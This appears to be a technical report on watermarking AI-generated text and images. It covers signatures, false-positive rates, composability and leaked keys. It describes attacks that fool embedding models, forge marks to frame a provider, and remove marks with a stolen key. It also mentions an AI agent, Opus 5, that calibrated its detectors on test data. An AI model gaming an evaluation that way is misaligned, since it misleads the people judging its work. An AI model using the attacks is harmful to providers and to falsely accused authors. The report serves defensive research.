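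The paper begins with a simple scheme that puts the signature in the image itself. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. The provider ignores the last bit of every value, signs what remains, and writes the signature into those last bits. No value changes by more than 1, so nobody can see the difference. However, almost any later processing destroys the mark.

To make a robust scheme, Fairoze and colleagues use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar-looking images get similar lists. The provider signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the image with an existing watermark. The detector extracts them, verifies the signature, and compares the signed embedding with the embedding of the image it is checking. The scheme is robust and unforgeable if the hidden watermark can hold enough data and nobody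 can find two different-looking images with similar embeddings.

That last condition failed in their experiments. The researchers collected matching pairs of images, which showed the same picture before and after heavy processing, and non-matching pairs, which showed different pictures. They then measured how often an embedding model rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one. SSCD, one of the best models, scored 0.986 out of 1. The researchers then used a standard 20-step attack, changing each colour value by at most 4, to make matching pairs seem less similar and non-matching pairs more similar. SSCD's score fell to 0.057, far worse than guessing. DINOv2, another leading model, resisted the attack better, but the researchers could break every model they tested.

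Their strongest argument is more general than this experiment. To recognise a processed image, a detector has to judge visual similarity, and neural networks are the best tools known for that. A public detector gives attackers full access to its network, and networks have so far been easy to fool with such access. Apple put one such network, NeuralHash, on users' devices in 2021 to recognise known images of child abuse, and researchers soon found ways to create different images that it treated as the same.

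Fairoze and colleagues were less worried about capacity. One public watermark could hide at most about 200 bits, too few even for a 384-bit signature, but they expected that limit to rise. The provider could also hide a reference to a database entry, although detection would then fail whenever the database was offline. They saw a weak tendency for better embedding models to resist attacks better, and they did not rule out a different approach.

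Lin and colleagues reply that a property-preserving hash could replace the embedding. Its guarantee holds even against attackers who know everything about it, so no attack like the one on SSCD would work. They admit that the Hamming predicate is not very useful here, since it would compare images by counting the bits that differ in their colour values. Hashes for ordinary geometric distance between images also exist, under a recently proposed assumption, but may be too inefficient. One could also hash the list of random numbers from which an image generator starts.

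The reply answers part of the objection. A property-preserving hash measures a simple distance reliably, but that distance must also match what people see. Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels can change most of its colour values without visibly changing the picture, and a hash based on those values would place the two versions far apart. The neural network's measure of similarity is closer to human perception but has no security guarantee. No existing method combines such a measure with a security guarantee. Text has a milder form of the same problem, because a paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning.

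### Defences for watermarks already in use

Most watermarks used in practice favour certain tokens and have no cryptographic protection against forgery. An attacker can collect many marked responses, train another model to imitate the bias, and use that model to write harmful text that the detector attributes to the provider.

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that works with existing watermarks. The provider keeps several secret keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests for all of them and accepts a text only if it finds exactly one. An attacker who trains on a mixture of responses tends to learn traces of several keys, so finding more than one is evidence of forgery. With four keys, the success rate of the attacks they tested on harmful text fell from as high as 87 per cent to as low as 1 per cent.

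The proven bound is much weaker. With r keys, it limits the attacker's success to (1 − 1/r)^(r−1), which is 42 per cent for four keys and stays above 36 per cent however many keys the provider adds. It assumes that the forged text triggers each key independently with the same probability, and it does not cover an attacker who can sort the responses by key. Aremu and colleagues say that this is not cryptographic unforgeability. The detector may also label an honest user's text a forgery if it combines long passages from two responses, since with four keys those passages will have different keys three times out of four.

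*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes another approach, by Feng and colleagues, that adds two signals to each text using independent keys. Only one survives light edits. If the detector finds that signal but not the other, someone has probably altered the text since the model wrote it, for instance by adding a harmful sentence to a genuine response.

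## How can an ideal functionality allow for a measurable false-positive rate?

Most watermark detectors in use today are statistical tests, which make mistakes at some fixed rate. A provider might accept 1 wrongly flagged text in 100, or 1 in 10,000. The ideal mechanisms described so far never wrongly flag a text, and a faithful detector may disagree with them only with negligible probability. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is small but not negligible, because it doesn't shrink as the security parameter grows. To specify real detectors, a designer therefore has to decide which errors the trusted party may make.

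### Three errors with the same name

Suppose someone who has never seen marked text writes an essay whose words happen to match the key well enough for the detector to accept it. The essay doesn't depend on the key, so ordinary soundness covers this case. Anyone with access to the detector can estimate how often this happens by running the detector on a large collection of human writing. Advertised false-positive rates usually refer to this event.

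A detector can also wrongly flag a student who reads a model's draft and then writes something different. Song and Shahabi's faithfulness condition covers this case, but ordinary soundness does not. Such false positives have no single rate because the risk depends on how much of the model's wording the student has picked up.

The remaining case is deliberate forgery, which unforgeability covers. For forgery, a measured false-positive rate shows only how little work an attacker needs. If the detector accepts 1 in 10,000 unrelated texts, an attacker who can query it can write a harmful message in 10,000 very different wordings and expect about one to pass. A program could do this quickly, so a detector with a fixed false-positive rate can't be unforgeable in the formal sense. The European Commission's code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results may be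 unreliable. This restriction also limits how many wordings an attacker can try.

### How a detector sets its threshold

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark in Claude's text as a version of SynthID-Text. In this scheme, the key assigns each token in a text a series of bits, one for each layer of the tournament that chose the token. In human text these bits behave like fair coin flips, so about half are 1s. Marked text has slightly more. The simplest detector, which Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, computes

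z = (ḡ − ½) / √(1/(4mn)),

where ḡ is the average of all the bits, m the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The result is the distance from one half in standard deviations. The provider first chooses a false-positive rate, which determines the threshold. Human text exceeds 2.33 about 1 time in 100, and 3.72 about 1 time in 10,000.

With a stricter threshold, the detector misses more marked text, but longer text offsets this. The table shows how much marked text the detector finds when a scheme has 30 layers and 52 per cent of the bits in marked text are 1s.

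| Length in tokens | False positives 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78% | 27% | 5% |
| 400 | 98% | 75% | 36% |
| 800 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

If a school checks 10,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and the model wrote 1,000 of them, the 1-in-100 threshold catches about 780 and wrongly flags about 90, so about one in ten flagged students is innocent. The 1-in-10,000 threshold wrongly flags about one student but misses nearly three quarters of the model's essays.

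The threshold must also depend on length, because the average varies more in short texts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a SynthID configuration that wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of human texts. One was a standard typing-test sentence that scored 0.5656. With 30 layers, an average that high would occur by chance in about 1 per cent of ten-token sentences, but practically never in a text of 400 tokens.

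A person who reuses phrases from the model's output is more likely to be falsely flagged. Each token's bits in SynthID-Text depend on the four tokens before it, so a run of five copied tokens carries some of the mark. Suppose a student writes a 200-token essay in which 40 tokens are copied from a marked draft, each together with the four tokens before it. In the example above, the chance of a flag rises from 1 per cent to about 4.4 per cent at the looser threshold, and from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 at the stricter one.

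A detection rate means little without the model, the language and the kind of text, because measured rates vary widely. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports tests of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, in which the detector did little better than chance on code. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) reports much better results on chatbot replies, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With one model, the detector found 95 per cent of English replies and 90 per cent of Chinese ones, falling to 71 and 53 per cent after paraphrasing.

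In its code, which applies even to texts just over 200 tokens long, the Commission asks providers to demonstrate low error rates on varied content but sets no maximum rate. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no provider has published how it calibrated its detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives no error rate and describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

### A good average can hide a bad key

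Even a published false-positive rate may not apply to the key a provider uses. Gloaguen and colleagues give a deliberately naive example in which the key divides the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over all keys, each text has at most a 1 per cent chance of being flagged. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

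In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found milder versions of this problem in watermarks that companies use. They tested 1,000 keys for each scheme at an advertised false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For textGrain, which OpenAI offers to API users, the average rate across keys stayed near 1 per cent, but some keys had much higher rates. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so they rebuilt it from a technical report.

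SynthID's main detector uses a trained score with no known theoretical distribution, which is why *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score instead. A provider can calibrate the trained score by computing it for, say, 999 human texts, then flagging a new text only if at most nine of them score at least as high. This controls the false-positive rate for the key in use if new texts resemble the calibration texts. When Dao and colleagues applied the calibrated detector to Python code, the error rate was too high for every key. Across their tests of text and image watermarks, the worst rates exceeded 40 per cent.

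*Watermarking* (2026) uses calibration to set separate tolerances for wrongly attributing a text to a model and for wrongly ruling the model out. A provider can therefore treat wrongly attributing a text as the more serious error, but the method relies on suitable calibration texts.

For schemes with a proven key-average rate, a stricter threshold solves the problem. If the provider wants a rate of at most a for all but a fraction d of keys, it sets the threshold so that the average rate over keys is at most a · d. No more than a fraction d of keys can then have rates above a, because otherwise the average would exceed a · d. To stay within an overall error of 1 per cent, Dao and colleagues choose a and d that add up to at most 1 per cent. With 0.5 per cent for each, the average false-positive rate must be at most 1 in 40,000.

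In the earlier example, this lowers detection from 78 to 17 per cent at 200 tokens, and from 98 to 63 per cent at 400. Dao and colleagues report a small loss for most of the watermarks they tested. When Gloaguen and colleagues had AI agents design new watermarks, both GPT-6 Astra agents chose the same kind of correction, while Opus 5 calibrated its detectors on test data. Detection after paraphrasing rose by 13 to 15 percentage points when the correction was loosened until GPT-6 Astra's best schemes only just passed the researchers' statistical check.

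The correction applies to a collection of human texts fixed before the provider draws its key. It does not cover authors who have picked up the model's phrases. It also can't be used for SynthID's calibrated detector, because it requires a proven false-positive rate averaged over keys, which that detector lacks.

### Why a fixed rate fails the error-free ideal

The environment in universal composability can submit many texts, so small error rates add up. Suppose the detector flags human texts independently with probability 1 in 10,000. The environment submits 10,000 human texts and outputs 1 if the detector accepts any of them. With the error-free ideal this never happens. With the real detector it happens with probability

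1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The environment can therefore easily distinguish the detector from the ideal functionality, so the detector does not realise it. A single text is enough in principle, since even a distinguishing advantage of 1 in 10,000 is not negligible.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent across texts. Suppose instead that 1 key in 100 flags 1 per cent of human texts, while the other keys flag none. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of any error among the 10,000 texts is now only about 1 per cent. The environment is therefore less likely to tell the real and ideal worlds apart, yet a provider that draws a bad key wrongly flags about 100 authors. Because the universal composability test averages over keys, the difference between the two worlds can be small even when a particular key causes serious problems for everyone subject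 to it.

A provider could make the rate negligible by requiring much more evidence. In the SynthID example, the detector finds half of all marked texts of about 110 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A rate of 2^(−100) would require about 2,700 tokens, which is longer than many chatbot responses.

### One text and many keys

The same arithmetic applies if a provider gives each customer a different key. A human text tested against 10,000 independent keys, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, matches at least one of them with probability 63 per cent. The detector then wrongly attributes the text to the model and names a customer who had nothing to do with it. Providers might also use separate keys for separate purposes. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) suggests one for polishing a human draft and another for writing from scratch.

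Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, analysed a detector that computes a score for every key and accepts if the highest reaches a threshold τ. Each score is an average over T tokens, and unrelated text averages 1. With K keys, they prove that the false-positive rate is at most

1 − (1 − e^(T(1 − (1 − 1/e)τ)))^K.

For 200 tokens and a threshold of 1.65, the bound on the false-positive rate is about 1 in 5,400 with one key, 17 per cent with 1,000 keys and 84 per cent with 10,000. Doubling the length to 400 tokens reduces the bound for 10,000 keys to 0.03 per cent. Fu and Russell describe the growth with the number of keys, K, as exponential, but in their formula the bound is roughly proportional to K until it levels off near 100 per cent.

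The bound also greatly overstates the risk. The proof uses a standard tail estimate but fixes a parameter instead of optimising it. With the best value, the bound for one key and 200 tokens falls to about 1 in 9 trillion. The formula correctly shows that the risk rises with more keys and falls with longer texts, but a provider shouldn't use the formula to choose a threshold.

Fu and Russell used a seven-billion-parameter model and tuned the thresholds on separate data. They compared the usual detector with one that uses some tokens to carry a mark common to all users and the rest to identify the user. The version in the table accepts a text only if both signals are strong enough.

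| Number of keys | False positives, usual detector | False positives, two signals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| 200 | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| 2,000 | 29.5% | 9.5% |

The common mark uses the same key for everyone, so its false-positive bound doesn't depend on the number of users. However, using it leaves less evidence about who the user was. In the main experiment, with 1,000 users, the share of texts with a fully correct verdict fell from 75.4 to 71.8 per cent. Even the improved error rates are far too high for accusing anyone.

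A simpler remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of keys. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 100 with 10,000 keys, the provider tests each key at an error rate of 1 in a million. In the table of text lengths above, this cuts the detection rate at 200 tokens from 78 to 5 per cent, but the rate at 800 tokens is still 93 per cent.

Watermarks that carry a message have the same problem, since each possible message gives the decoder another chance to find an accidental match. *XMark* (2026) warns that such decoders may return a message even from unmarked text. It reports 94 per cent detection for its own method at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

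He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, calculate how well any such scheme could do. Let Q(x) be the model's probability of writing text x, α the permitted false-positive rate and m the number of messages. If the mark leaves the distribution of text unchanged and neither the text nor the key alone reveals the message, the decoder must fail on marked text with probability at least

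Σ_x max(Q(x) − α/m, 0).

To see why, consider one text x. Over the choice of key, the decoder can find a message in x with probability at most α, since otherwise the false-positive rate for a human who wrote x would exceed α. The probabilities of decoding x to each of the m messages therefore add up to at most α. Averaged over messages, x can contribute at most α/m to the probability of correct decoding, however often the model writes it.

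Suppose α is 1 in 10,000 and the model writes coin flips. In principle, 14 flips are enough to detect a mark without error, and 27 are enough to distinguish 10,000 messages, so identifying users requires little extra text. Real schemes need far more text, partly because they have to survive edits, which this calculation ignores. If the model gives the same answer 90 per cent of the time, any scheme must miss almost 90 per cent of its responses. He and colleagues show that changing the model's probabilities to make the mark easier to detect helps only a little. If no event's probability may change by more than 5 percentage points, the failure rate can fall by at most 5 points.

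### Writing the errors into the specification

The following three designs are original to this report. They cover texts that don't depend on the key, the case in which providers can measure a false-positive rate.

When someone submits a text that is not attributable, the trusted party accepts it with probability ε and otherwise rejects it. It stores the verdict and repeats it if the same text is submitted again. Without this record, an environment could resubmit a wrongly flagged text and see the verdict change, which never happens with a deterministic detector. An environment that submits 10,000 independent texts sees errors at the same rate in the real and ideal worlds.

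An environment can still distinguish the real and ideal worlds by changing one word in a wrongly flagged text. In SynthID this affects the bits of only about five tokens, so the real detector will often flag the new version too, whereas the trusted party tosses a new coin and almost certainly does not flag it. The designer could make errors on similar texts agree, give some keys higher rates than others, and treat code separately from prose. But each addition copies more of the real detector into the specification, until the trusted party simply runs the detector and the specification no longer explains anything.

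This design guarantees that an author is wrongly accused only by chance, not because someone targeted them. When the author submits a text, the probability of a false flag is at most ε. Testing the same text again provides no new evidence, because the functionality returns the stored result.

**A limited number of chosen errors.** The trusted party could instead let the attacker choose which unattributable texts to accept, up to a total of B. This makes the simulator easy to build, because it can run the real detector on each submitted text and use up one of the B errors whenever the detector wrongly accepts. If each text independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of more than 10 errors among 10,000 texts is about 1 in 100 million, so B = 10 is enough.

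With the clustered errors described earlier, B = 10 fails for 1 key in 100, because each bad key produces about 100 mistakes. The designer must base B on a rate that holds for almost every key, such as the one Dao and colleagues guarantee. An environment can also use up the allowance by submitting small variations of one flagged text. To prevent this, the trusted party could count a group of similar texts as one error, but the attacker could then have every text in the group accepted.

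The guarantee is much weaker for an accused author than for a school. A school that checks 10,000 essays knows that at most ten verdicts are wrong, but the specification lets an attacker choose all ten victims. It therefore gives no individual protection to a student whom someone wants to harm, even if the real detector would make such targeting difficult.

**A bound that grows with the number of queries.** The designer can also keep the error-free ideal and state how far the real detector may depart from it. If every text fixed before the key has at most an ε chance of a flag, the chance of any error in q texts is at most

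q · ε.

This holds even if the environment chooses each text after seeing the previous verdicts. Until the first mistake, every verdict is a rejection, which the environment could have predicted, so its choices still don't depend on the key. If the environment has also received marked responses, the proof requires undetectability, which SynthID-Text lacks over many queries.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1 per cent for 100 texts, but at 10,000 texts it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. To keep it at 1 per cent for 10,000 texts, the provider needs an error rate of 1 in a million, which reduces detection, as shown earlier. The bound holds even if errors aren't independent, and a school can use it to work out how many essays it can check before it should expect a mistake.

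An author is guaranteed that, before the provider drew its key, the chance of their text being flagged was at most ε. This guarantee is little help once the provider has drawn a bad key, so the specification should also limit the false-positive rate for almost every key. Of the three designs, this one seems the most useful for a disciplinary procedure, because it doesn't falsely treat errors as independent or let anyone choose whose text is wrongly flagged. It still doesn't help an author prove that a particular verdict was wrong. A detector based on robust signatures could return the model's original passage for comparison, but a statistical detector can return only a score.

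## What would full universal composability add?

Besides its detector, a school that disciplines students over flagged essays has a login system, a record of submissions and an appeals process, and its verdicts may come from a company that uses the same key for other schools. None of this appears in Alrabiah and colleagues' definition of an ideal code, which doesn't assign the keys to any particular party and lets the attacker query the decoder but never obtain its key.

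Universal composability makes the designer fill in these details. The specification has to name the parties, separate sessions that use different keys, and state what happens when an attacker takes over a party, which cryptographers call corruption. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a design for managing personal attributes privately, describes the usual convention for corruption. In the real world, the attacker gains control of a party by sending it a special message. In the ideal world, the attacker sends such messages to the functionality, whose program specifies their effect. The composition theorem then lets the school analyse its whole procedure as if a trusted party gave the verdicts.

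In August 2026 Cao published two specifications of this kind for pseudorandom codes, in a paper accepted by the CANS 2026 cryptography conference. One is for codes whose keys are all secret, and the other is for codes with a public encoding key, for which Alrabiah and colleagues had seen no obvious ideal functionality.

### Corruption fixed in advance

Under non-adaptive corruption, the attacker must choose which parties to control before the protocol starts. Cao finds that the composable definitions then recover the earlier definitions of ideal security for secret-key codes and CCA-style security for public-key codes. Canetti's theorem about signatures has the same form and lets designers keep working with the simpler definitions. The agreement is also a useful check on the new functionalities, since Arapinis and colleagues found published functionalities that lacked properties readers expected.

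These results are about codes. They don't make a watermark for ordinary prose composable, because the mismatches from embedding remain.

Non-adaptive corruption covers a customer who was dishonest from the start, but not the theft of a key that has been in use for months.

### A key stolen after five million responses

Suppose a thief copies the detection key from a server after the provider's model has written five million responses, each carrying a codeword. The thief can use the key to search the web for the provider's text. If the code uses hidden parity checks, the thief can also solve linear equations to find a small set of changes that makes the mark undetectable. Alrabiah and colleagues note that the share of bits that must change shrinks towards zero as codewords get longer.

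A specification has to define which guarantees still hold after the theft. One possible rule, which is hard to realise, keeps all earlier verdicts in force but lets the attacker decide later verdicts on any text that the log does not contain word for word.

The environment can collect responses, wait until the key is stolen, and then run the detector itself with that key. In the real world, the detector accepts the old responses. In the ideal world, the functionality produced the old codewords, which Cao calls dummy codewords, without using a key. The simulator must then invent a key that accepts all of these codewords and the strings close to them but rejects unrelated strings. Cao calls a code that allows this a decoder-non-committing code, and finds that any realisation secure against adaptive corruption, in which the attacker can take over parties at any time, must contain one.

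The signature functionality avoids this difficulty by letting the attacker choose the signatures. If the simulator could choose the codewords in the same way, it could run the real algorithms from the start and hand over the real key when the theft happened. But the specification would no longer require codewords to look random, and a code with an obvious pattern could realise it.

### The same problem in encryption

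Suppose Alice sends Bob encrypted messages, and an attacker later takes over Bob's computer and finds his key. The simulator had to produce the ciphertexts without access to the messages, and it must now produce a key that decrypts them to the messages Alice sent. Each key decrypts the ciphertexts to one sequence of messages, so if Alice sent 300 one-bit messages and keys have 256 bits, a suitable key exists for at most 2^256 of the 2^300 possible sequences, or about 1 in 18 trillion.

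*Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs* (Nielsen, 2002) proves that encryption without back-and-forth messages cannot solve this problem in the ordinary model of computation. *A Note on Non-Committing Encryption in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Banerjee, Gupta and colleagues) specifies that the impossibility applies when the number of messages is unbounded.

A random oracle avoids this problem if the simulator can program it, that is, choose its answers as it goes along. Suppose Alice masks each message with a hash value. The simulator can send random strings, wait until it learns the messages, and then set the hash values so that the strings decrypt correctly. But a real hash function's outputs are fixed. Nielsen (2001), in *Non-Committing Encryption is Too Easy in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that the simulator can no longer send the strings first and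 fit them to the messages later, whatever function replaces the oracle.

### Why hidden parity checks can't explain old codewords

Cao proves that codes based on sparse parity checks, the kind Alrabiah and colleagues use, cannot be made non-committing. The proof shows that these codes have a property called targeted low opening capacity, and that no code with this property can be both robust and non-committing.

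A separate calculation shows why a simulator runs out of keys that fit truly random dummies. If codewords have 1,000 bits, each secret check covers 10 positions, and the encoder flips 5 per cent of the bits, a real codeword passes each check about 67 per cent of the time. The simulator must therefore find checks that about two thirds of the dummies pass, but a random string passes any given check only half the time.

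There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible checks. With 10,000 dummies, the probability that any of these checks has a pass rate of 60 per cent or more is below 1 in 10^63. The mask in the key doesn't help, because it can only swap passing and failing. Since no suitable key exists, the simulator could not find one even with unlimited computing power. To avoid the problem at these sizes, a provider would have to replace its key at least every 900 responses or so.

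This failure means that the composition theorem no longer covers a system whose keys can leak partway through. The thief gains no new attack, but the provider needs a separate argument for whatever it wants to guarantee after a leak.

### Two sketched compilers

Cao also sketches two compilers, which are general methods for turning error-correcting codes into non-committing pseudorandom codes. The secret-key compiler needs a puncturable pseudorandom function and indistinguishability obfuscation. The owner of a puncturable pseudorandom function can make a restricted key that computes every value except those at chosen inputs, and the missing values still look random to anyone with the restricted key. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs it came from, provided both have the same length and behave identically.

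The public-key compiler uses a smooth projective hash function. Someone with the secret key can hash any input. Someone with just the public key can hash an input only if it belongs to a special set and they have evidence that it does. To them, the hash of any other input looks random.

Both compilers avoid the barrier with what Cao calls programmable acceptance. Hidden parity checks determine which strings the decoder accepts, so the simulator has little freedom. If acceptance is programmable, the simulator can make the dummies count as valid.

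The length of the key still limits how many random dummies the simulator can explain. A revealed key that accepted 1 in 1,000 unrelated strings would fail a simple test, so the simulator needs a key that accepts fewer. Any one such key accepts a random dummy with probability below 1 in 1,000, so explaining each dummy takes about 10 bits of key. Five million dummies therefore need a key of at least 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. A provider could store a key that large, but must fix its length before knowing how many responses the model will write. To cover an unlimited number, a scheme needs dummies that only look random, or some setup, separate from the key, that the simulator can program.

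The compilers' usefulness for watermarks also depends on how many errors the resulting codes tolerate. The limit proved by Garg and colleagues applies to any compiler that uses its tools only as black boxes, so the share of edits its codes tolerate must shrink as the security parameter grows.

### Who can run the detector?

A public encoding key creates another obstacle, because anyone can use it to make codewords that the functionality has never logged. Suppose the environment makes one and submits it to an honest decoder. The real decoder returns the encoded message. The simulator has to recognise the string as a codeword to produce the same answer in the ideal world. If it could do this from public information alone, anyone else could too, and codewords would no longer look random.

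Cao calls this the fresh-codeword explanation barrier. Commitments between two parties failed for a similar reason, since a dishonest Bob could run the simulator himself. The remedy is also similar, as Cao concludes that a public-key code can realise the functionality only with a trapdoor or an idealised setup. Cao also concludes that watermark detection based on pseudorandom codes is "inherently designated-verifier", meaning that only people given a secret by the provider can run the detector.

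That conclusion is consistent with the public-key schemes that researchers have proved secure in the random oracle model. The two seem to conflict only if we ignore which key each scheme publishes.

| Scheme | Published key | Can anyone run the detector? | Who cannot recognise the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao's public-key functionality | Encoding key | No | Anyone without the decoding key |
| CCA-secure code by Alrabiah and colleagues | Encoding key | No | Anyone without the decoding key |
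| Public-key watermark by Lin and colleagues | Verification key | Yes | Anyone without the verification key |

The code by Alrabiah and colleagues fits Cao's conclusion. Its encoder takes its random choices and authentication tag from a public hash, which the proof models as a random oracle, so an attacker has practically no chance of making a valid codeword without computing that hash.

In the random oracle model, every hash computation is a query that an algorithm in the proof can observe. The algorithm can therefore rebuild each codeword the attacker could have made. It answers decoding queries without the decoding key by comparing each submitted string with these codewords and with the log. Outside the proof, nobody can observe the hashes an attacker computes on a private computer, so the method doesn't give the public a detector.

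The newer codes that achieve CCA security without a random oracle don't contradict Cao either, because the comparison world in the definition of CCA security already contains the real decoder, whose key serves as a trapdoor.

The public-key watermark by Lin and colleagues lets anyone run the detector, but it lacks the undetectability that causes the barrier, since anyone with the verification key can see the mark. It also uses no pseudorandom code. A watermark that uses one can still allow public detection if the provider publishes the decoding key and relies on signatures to prevent forgery. Cao's conclusion therefore applies to watermarks that must remain undetectable to anyone with only public information.

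### Keys that detect only some texts

A provider can also give out detection keys that each work on only part of its output. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an academic conference. A dishonest author who could run the detector could keep editing a generated paper until it was no longer flagged, and an area chair with the full key could test papers outside their own field. The paper's scheme gives each chair a key that works for only one field.

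To write a marked response, the program follows three steps:

1. The model drafts a response, and a classifier labels its subject.
2. A secret function turns the label into a seed, from which the program generates the key for a pseudorandom code.
3. The model writes the response again, using a codeword from that code in place of its random choices.

The function in the second step is a constrained pseudorandom function, so the provider can issue keys that compute it only for certain labels. A chair with the medical key can rebuild the code for medical papers, but every other paper looks unmarked to that chair. The provider needs only one master key. If labels consisted of 50 yes-or-no attributes, giving each combination its own independent key would require 2^50 keys.

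The scheme limits the damage from a leak. If the provider with five million responses had issued keys by subject, a stolen medical key would expose only the medical responses. But in the security definitions, the attacker gets one key at the start, before it has seen any responses. The definitions don't cover a key stolen partway through, or two chairs who combine their keys. The proof also assumes that small edits almost never change the classifier's label, which is a demanding requirement for a neural network.

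Huang and colleagues tested a prototype on a Llama model with one billion parameters and five subjects. Each key detected between 86 and 98 per cent of the texts on its own subject, and between 14 and 33 per cent of the texts on other subjects. They attribute the detections on other subjects to the false-positive rate of their code, which would mean that the keys reveal little outside their scope. But the keys flag nearly a quarter of those texts on average, which is too many for a detection to support an accusation.

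### Composing marked programs

Liu and Zhandry (2024), in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, use "composability" in a different sense. They study whether designers can build a marked program out of marked parts. A company can mark a program that contains a secret key, such as one that decrypts messages, in order to trace pirated copies. A pirate succeeds by producing a program that still does the job but from which nobody can extract the mark.

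One example is an encryption scheme whose key has two parts, one for a pseudorandom function that hides the message and one for an authentication code that reveals tampering. If both parts have marked versions, the combined scheme does too. A pirate's program that breaks the combined scheme must also break one of its parts, so the tracing algorithm for that part can extract the mark.

The theorem applies only if the scheme uses its parts as black boxes and its security proof does not depend on what the attacker did before the final stage. The second requirement is needed because a pirate who has the marked key can use it in private. Proofs about signatures often fail to meet it, since deciding whether a signature is a forgery requires knowing which messages the signer has already signed.

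Under the universal composability theorem, a protocol's comparison with a trusted party still holds when the protocol is used inside almost any larger one. Liu and Zhandry's theorem guarantees only that a traceable program stays traceable under particular constructions, and it involves neither a trusted party nor an environment.

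## Is an ideal functionality better than a list of properties?

Liu and Zhandry prove their theorem without describing a trusted party, and most researchers who study watermarks also define and prove each guarantee separately. An ideal functionality is harder to write, and it may be impossible to realise even when real schemes satisfy every property on the list. Datta and colleagues showed that this happens for commitments. An ideal functionality is therefore worth the extra work only if it supports an argument that a list can't, or reveals a gap that researchers would miss if they used a list.

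### An ideal watermark from 2007

The idea of comparing a watermark with an ideal is older than watermarks for language models. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (2007), studied marks in pictures, films and other digital objects. Attackers at the time kept finding new ways to misuse such marks, such as copying a mark from one picture to another or slightly altering an unmarked picture so that it appeared marked. After each discovery, researchers defined a new property and designed new schemes, a cycle that Hopper and colleagues call an "arms race".

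One proposed ideal scheme keeps a list of marked objects. It marks an object by adding it to the list and tests an object by searching the list for something similar. A real scheme that always agreed with this one would resist any attack, known or future, that works by making the detector's verdict wrong.

However, a direct comparison between the ideal functionality and the real detector fails. Suppose an attacker takes an unmarked picture, asks for a marked version, and then submits the original to the detector. The ideal functionality now counts the original as marked because it resembles an entry on its list. The real detector has no list, so the request doesn't change its output on the original. Song and Shahabi encountered the same problem in 2025, when they showed that a fixed key can't track a predictable ledger.

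Hopper and colleagues solve the problem by distinguishing where the objects come from. They imagine a studio that marks its own new films and also marks videos that a hacker sends in. The detector must accept anything similar to one of the studio's marked films and reject anything unlike every marked object. It may accept or reject an object that resembles only a marked version of the hacker's own videos. These rules have the same form as the lower and upper mechanisms that Song and Shahabi later used for language models.

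Hopper and colleagues define resistance to removal and resistance to forgery as separate properties, but use them as building blocks for an ideal, so their work isn't a pure example of the list style. They show how to reach the ideal from schemes that have both properties only weakly.

### What separate properties make easier

Suppose attackers can remove a mark 90 per cent of the time and forge a mark 1 per cent of the time. The designer can put several marks on each object, each with an independent key. If the detector accepts an object when it finds any of the marks, removal becomes harder and forgery easier. Requiring all of the marks has the opposite effect.

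Hopper and colleagues alternate the two rules. They begin with 20 marks, any one of which is enough for acceptance. In each later round, they take four independent copies of the current scheme and group them into two pairs. The new scheme accepts an object only if at least one copy in each pair does. The table gives upper limits on the attacker's chance of success, omitting a small extra term in the proof.

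| Arrangement | Number of marks | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 90% | 1% |
| Any of 20 marks | 20 | 12% | 20% |
| After one round | 80 | 3% | 16% |
| After three rounds | 1,280 | 0.0006% | 4% |
| After five rounds | 20,480 | Practically never | 0.02% |

Every mark changes the object a little, so 20,480 marks would probably ruin a picture. The theorem is more useful for showing that schemes can't exist. If someone proves that no scheme can meet the ideal for some kind of object, the theorem implies that even rather weak schemes that would survive repeated marking are impossible for that kind of object.

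Cohen and colleagues apply the same modular approach to text. Their robustness condition guarantees detection when a text approximates enough blocks of the model's output. A designer can improve a scheme by accepting looser approximations, requiring fewer blocks, or letting shorter passages count as blocks. Their constructions leave the definitions of "block" and "approximates" open, so one proof covers many schemes.

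For example, a provider might want to embed a 20-bit customer number using a watermark that can only answer "marked" or "unmarked". It draws 40 keys, one for each possible value of each bit. For every new block, the program picks one of the 20 bit positions at random and marks the block with the key for the customer's bit at that position. The detector tries all 40 keys and reads off the number. If a text contains at least

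20 · (ln 20 + 20) ≈ 460

approximate blocks, the chance that any position is missing is at most about 2 in a billion. The blocks can appear in any order and come from any of the customer's responses.

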